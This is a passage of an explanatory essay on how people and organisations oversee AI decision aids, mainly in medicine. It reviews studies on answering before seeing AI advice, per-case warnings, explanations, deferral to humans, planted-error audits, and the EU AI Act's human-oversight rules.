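The order affected the AI too. In a sample of 29 cases for each order, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had received the doctor's answers, and in 3% of the cases where it had not. The AI had instructions to disregard those answers. A second opinion that repeats the first is less likely to correct it. A hospital can avoid this by running the AI on the case before giving it the doctor's answer, and hiding the result until the doctor has answered.

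Among doctors who followed the instructions, answering first took about a minute and a half longer per case. It may also make patients more comfortable with AI. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports that patients' aversion to AI in diagnosis disappeared when the doctor formed an independent assessment first. Answering first is most useful when the person is about as accurate as the aid. When the aid is much more accurate, answering first may mainly lead people to stick with their own mistakes.

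### Warnings about particular cases

A general warning that an aid can be wrong doesn't help people work out which advice to check. The students in the 1999 flight simulator had such a warning and still followed most of the wrong instructions. In their 2026 trial, Qazi and colleagues therefore added a warning for each case.

Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 72 doctors trained in AI to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without warnings. Three of the six cases contained planted errors. Doctors in the warning group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests and a traffic light beside each recommendation. The researchers set the colour by asking three language models, including GPT-5.1, to rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

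The warnings raised diagnostic reasoning scores by 7.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points in the group's 2025 trial, so the warnings may recover about half of such a loss, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The doctors saw the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

Qazi and colleagues call the warnings a nudge, but the traffic light works more like a second decision aid because it gives the doctor new evidence about the case. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, which probably made the errors easier for the other models to recognise. In ordinary use, different language models often make the same mistakes, as Zöller and colleagues found with diagnoses, so the light could be green beside a wrong recommendation.

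Planted errors also make a warning look more reliable than it would be in practice, because false alarms make up a larger share of warnings when errors are rare, as with sepsis. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights mark an error, but if 5% are wrong, only 30% do. The light would still help doctors decide which recommendations to check, although they might mistakenly start to ignore it because most red lights would be false alarms. In the earlier example, a two-minute check was worthwhile at error rates above about 5%. Here 30% of the recommendations with a red light are wrong, compared with about 1% of the rest.

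### Explanations that make checking easier

Developers often add explanations to an aid so that users can see when its reasoning is faulty. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely examine each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the system is competent. If so, an explanation raises trust in wrong advice as much as in right advice.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people examine explanations when it is worth the effort. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task alone, many people will accept the answer unchecked. The researchers tested this in five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI system. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes but reduced it in hard ones, and they helped more when they were easier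 to understand. People also followed wrong advice less often when a right answer earned them more money.

Explanations work unusually well for mazes, because anyone can follow a suggested route and see whether it runs into a wall. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports a similar result for finding the shortest path through a network and for correcting spelling and grammar. Full explanations reduced over-reliance the most. Partial explanations, which the researchers had expected to make people think for themselves, reduced it less, but still helped compared with no explanation.

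Explanations are harder to use when they describe the model's calculation and the user cannot check the answer. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people online whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw how much each feature of the car contributed to the system's answer. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the system was right only half the time.

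Participants who found the system more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result. Both attitudes were associated with abandoning right answers for the system's wrong ones. After the researchers accounted for these attitudes, perceived transparency was associated with fewer such mistakes. On the study's scale, this protective effect was −0.26 and the harmful effect through these attitudes was +0.43, for a net harmful effect of +0.17. Perceived transparency was also associated with more switches from wrong answers to right ones, by about the same amount.

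This is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but used a survey after the task to measure how transparent participants found the system. Having followed the system's advice may have led people to rate the system as clearer and more competent. Receiving explanations correlated only weakly with following wrong advice (0.105), and that correlation could be due to chance. The study does show one way explanations could backfire, and why a user's feeling of understanding is a poor measure of an explanation's value.

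Explanations are most likely to help if they point to something the user can quickly verify. If an aid recommends stopping a drug because of a blood test, it can link to the result so that the doctor can check whether the result is from the right patient and week. But the doctor cannot tell from this check whether the aid has overlooked another test.

### Letting the aid pass cases to a person

An aid can also show its confidence level. One of Buçinca and colleagues' ordinary designs did this whenever the AI was uncertain, but participants did no better with it than with an explanation alone. The aid can instead abstain when it is uncertain and send the case to a person. This guarantees that someone looks at the case, and the person can judge it without seeing the aid's answer.

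The organisation has to decide how uncertain the aid must be before it abstains. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces research on this trade-off between errors and abstentions to a 1970 paper by Chow. Suppose a wrong decision costs L, a person's review costs c, and the person gets a share h of such cases wrong. If the aid's answer has a probability p of being right, the aid should pass on the case when

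1 − p > h + c/L

The aid should refer a case to a person only when its chance of error exceeds the person's by more than c/L, the burden of a review relative to the harm of a wrong decision. If a review takes 3 minutes and a wrong decision is as bad as losing 60 minutes, c/L is 5%. If the person gets 10% of such cases wrong, the aid should refer any case in which its own chance of error is above 15%. But uncertain cases are often hard for people too. If the person gets 25% of them wrong, the threshold rises to 30%.

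To apply the rule, a hospital can compare the aid and its doctors on past cases, grouped by the aid's stated confidence. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases:

| Aid's stated confidence | Cases | Aid's errors | Doctor's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 500 | 10 | 25 |
| 80% to 95% | 300 | 36 | 45 |
| Below 80% | 200 | 70 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 116 | 120 |

If the aid sends the doctor only the 200 least certain cases, the total falls to 10 + 36 + 50 = 96 errors, fewer than the aid or the doctor makes alone. If it also sends the middle group, the doctor has 300 more cases to read and the total rises to 105 errors.

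The number of cases an aid passes to people does not show whether the arrangement works. *READY or Not* (2026) makes this point about AI agents in companies and proposes testing the AI and the human review as one system. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes learning to defer, in which a model learns when to hand over a case from records of the expert's performance. Such a model needs many answers from each expert, and retraining when the staff change. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, offer a method that avoids this training. It lists the answers that remain plausible and picks the expert who is best at telling them apart. In tests on image datasets, it needed up to 91.3% fewer labelled examples from each expert.

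Abstention cannot catch errors that the aid makes with high confidence, and many language models are almost as confident when wrong as when right. In the invented example, nobody reviews the 500 cases where the aid is most certain. If a new group of patients raised the aid's error rate on those cases from 2% to 10%, the number of errors would rise from 10 to 50, and no doctor would see any of them.

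### Dividing the work

An organisation can also decide in advance which cases or tasks go to a person and which go to the aid. In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and counted the same evidence twice. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, most X-rays should go to either a radiologist or the AI system alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by AI.

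The large Swedish trial of breast screening divided the work less sharply. An AI system's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram. This reduced the radiologists' reading workload by about 44%, and they found more cancers than in standard screening. Radiologists in the AI group also saw the system's marks on the images, so the better detection may not have come from the division of work.

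The best division of work between people and a decision aid depends on the people as well as the aid. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* examined screening in which AI reads photographs of the back of the eye first, and arbitration settles disagreements with human readers. Arbitration can correct an AI error only if the human readers don't make the same one. The retina specialists in the study raised few false alarms, but some missed more disease than others. The researchers suggest pairing readers who seldom report disease with an AI system set to flag even slight signs of it.

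Dividing a single case into subtasks can let people and aids each do the parts they are better at. In Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors were good at seeing features in a biopsy and the formula was good at combining them. Today, a doctor could examine the patient and record the findings, and a model could suggest diagnoses from them. The division needs regular review, since a new version of the model may be better at tasks the doctor used to do better. People may also lose skill at tasks they no longer do, which matters if they have to take over when the aid fails.

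### Monitoring by the organisation

One doctor sees too few of an aid's errors to know how often it fails, but a hospital can combine the records of all its doctors. For each case, the hospital should record the aid's advice, the doctor's first judgement if there was one, the final decision and the outcome. It can then check whether doctors are right often enough when they override the aid to justify doing so, and give them the feedback that most experiments on human-AI work have lacked.

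Individual doctors' records need to be interpreted carefully, because luck has a large effect on small numbers. A doctor whose overrides are right half the time in the long run could easily be right in anywhere from 35% to 65% of 40 overrides. A hospital that rewarded or restricted doctors based on one month's figures would mostly be responding to chance.

A log of overrides also omits cases in which the doctor accepted wrong advice. Suppose doctors accept the aid's advice in 950 of 1,000 cases. The hospital can ask a specialist to judge a random 100 of those 950 without seeing the advice. If the specialist finds 3 wrong decisions, the best estimate for all 950 is about 28, though the true number could plausibly be from 6 to 80. A larger sample would narrow the range but take more of the specialist's time.

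The hospital should also retest the aid itself, especially after a software update or a change in patients. Small tests can miss a serious decline. If an aid's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the expected number of errors in 100 cases rises only from 2 to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 1,000 cases it rises from 20 to 40, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Neither test directly measures how well people notice errors when errors are rare. An organisation can measure this by planting errors. Airport security services have done something similar for many years, with software that adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. A hospital could insert wrong advice into a few cases and reveal it as soon as the doctor responds, before it can affect the patient. If doctors catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the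 catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 83%.

Planted errors may also keep people alert, since people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. But they must resemble the aid's real errors, or the catch rate will be misleading. Doctors also need to know that some errors are planted. Otherwise, they may think the aid is worse than it is and start rejecting good advice.

### Requiring a human overseer by law

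Many laws require a person to oversee AI systems to prevent harm. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which is called automation bias in the article.

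These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Some forbid decisions made by an algorithm alone, some require that an official be able to override the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume people can tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice, which experiments show people often can't do, even with explanations or training.

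Green also argues that the oversight policies can do harm even if the overseer does no worse than the algorithm alone. A government agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the official takes the blame, although the agency chose the algorithm and the vendor built it. Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could then go ahead only if the public approved the plan.

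Later evidence supports much of Green's first argument. About 90% of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm they could override, and a 20-hour course did not stop Pakistani doctors from following planted errors. Being aware of automation bias, as Article 14 asks, probably does little for people who lack the time or independent information to check. The Act also requires two people to separately verify each match made by a remote identification system, such as facial recognition, with some exceptions for police and border control. Adding a second crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulator, so the benefit will depend on whether the two people really check separately.

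The best reply to Green is that people can oversee an aid under the right conditions, which the law can require. The call workers in Allegheny County often corrected scores that were too low, because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records. Article 14 of the Act requires effective oversight, which a person who routinely clicks "accept" does not provide. Other articles require employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and developers to monitor their systems after sale. An overseer can also be useful without improving average accuracy, for example by listening to someone who disputes a decision or shutting down a system that has obviously failed.

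This reply works only if regulators ask for evidence that the oversight is effective, which is close to what Green proposes. Article 14 does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch. A regulator could ask a company to plant errors in its hiring system's recommendations and report how many its recruiters catch. If they caught only 5 of 50, the company could hardly claim that their oversight was effective.
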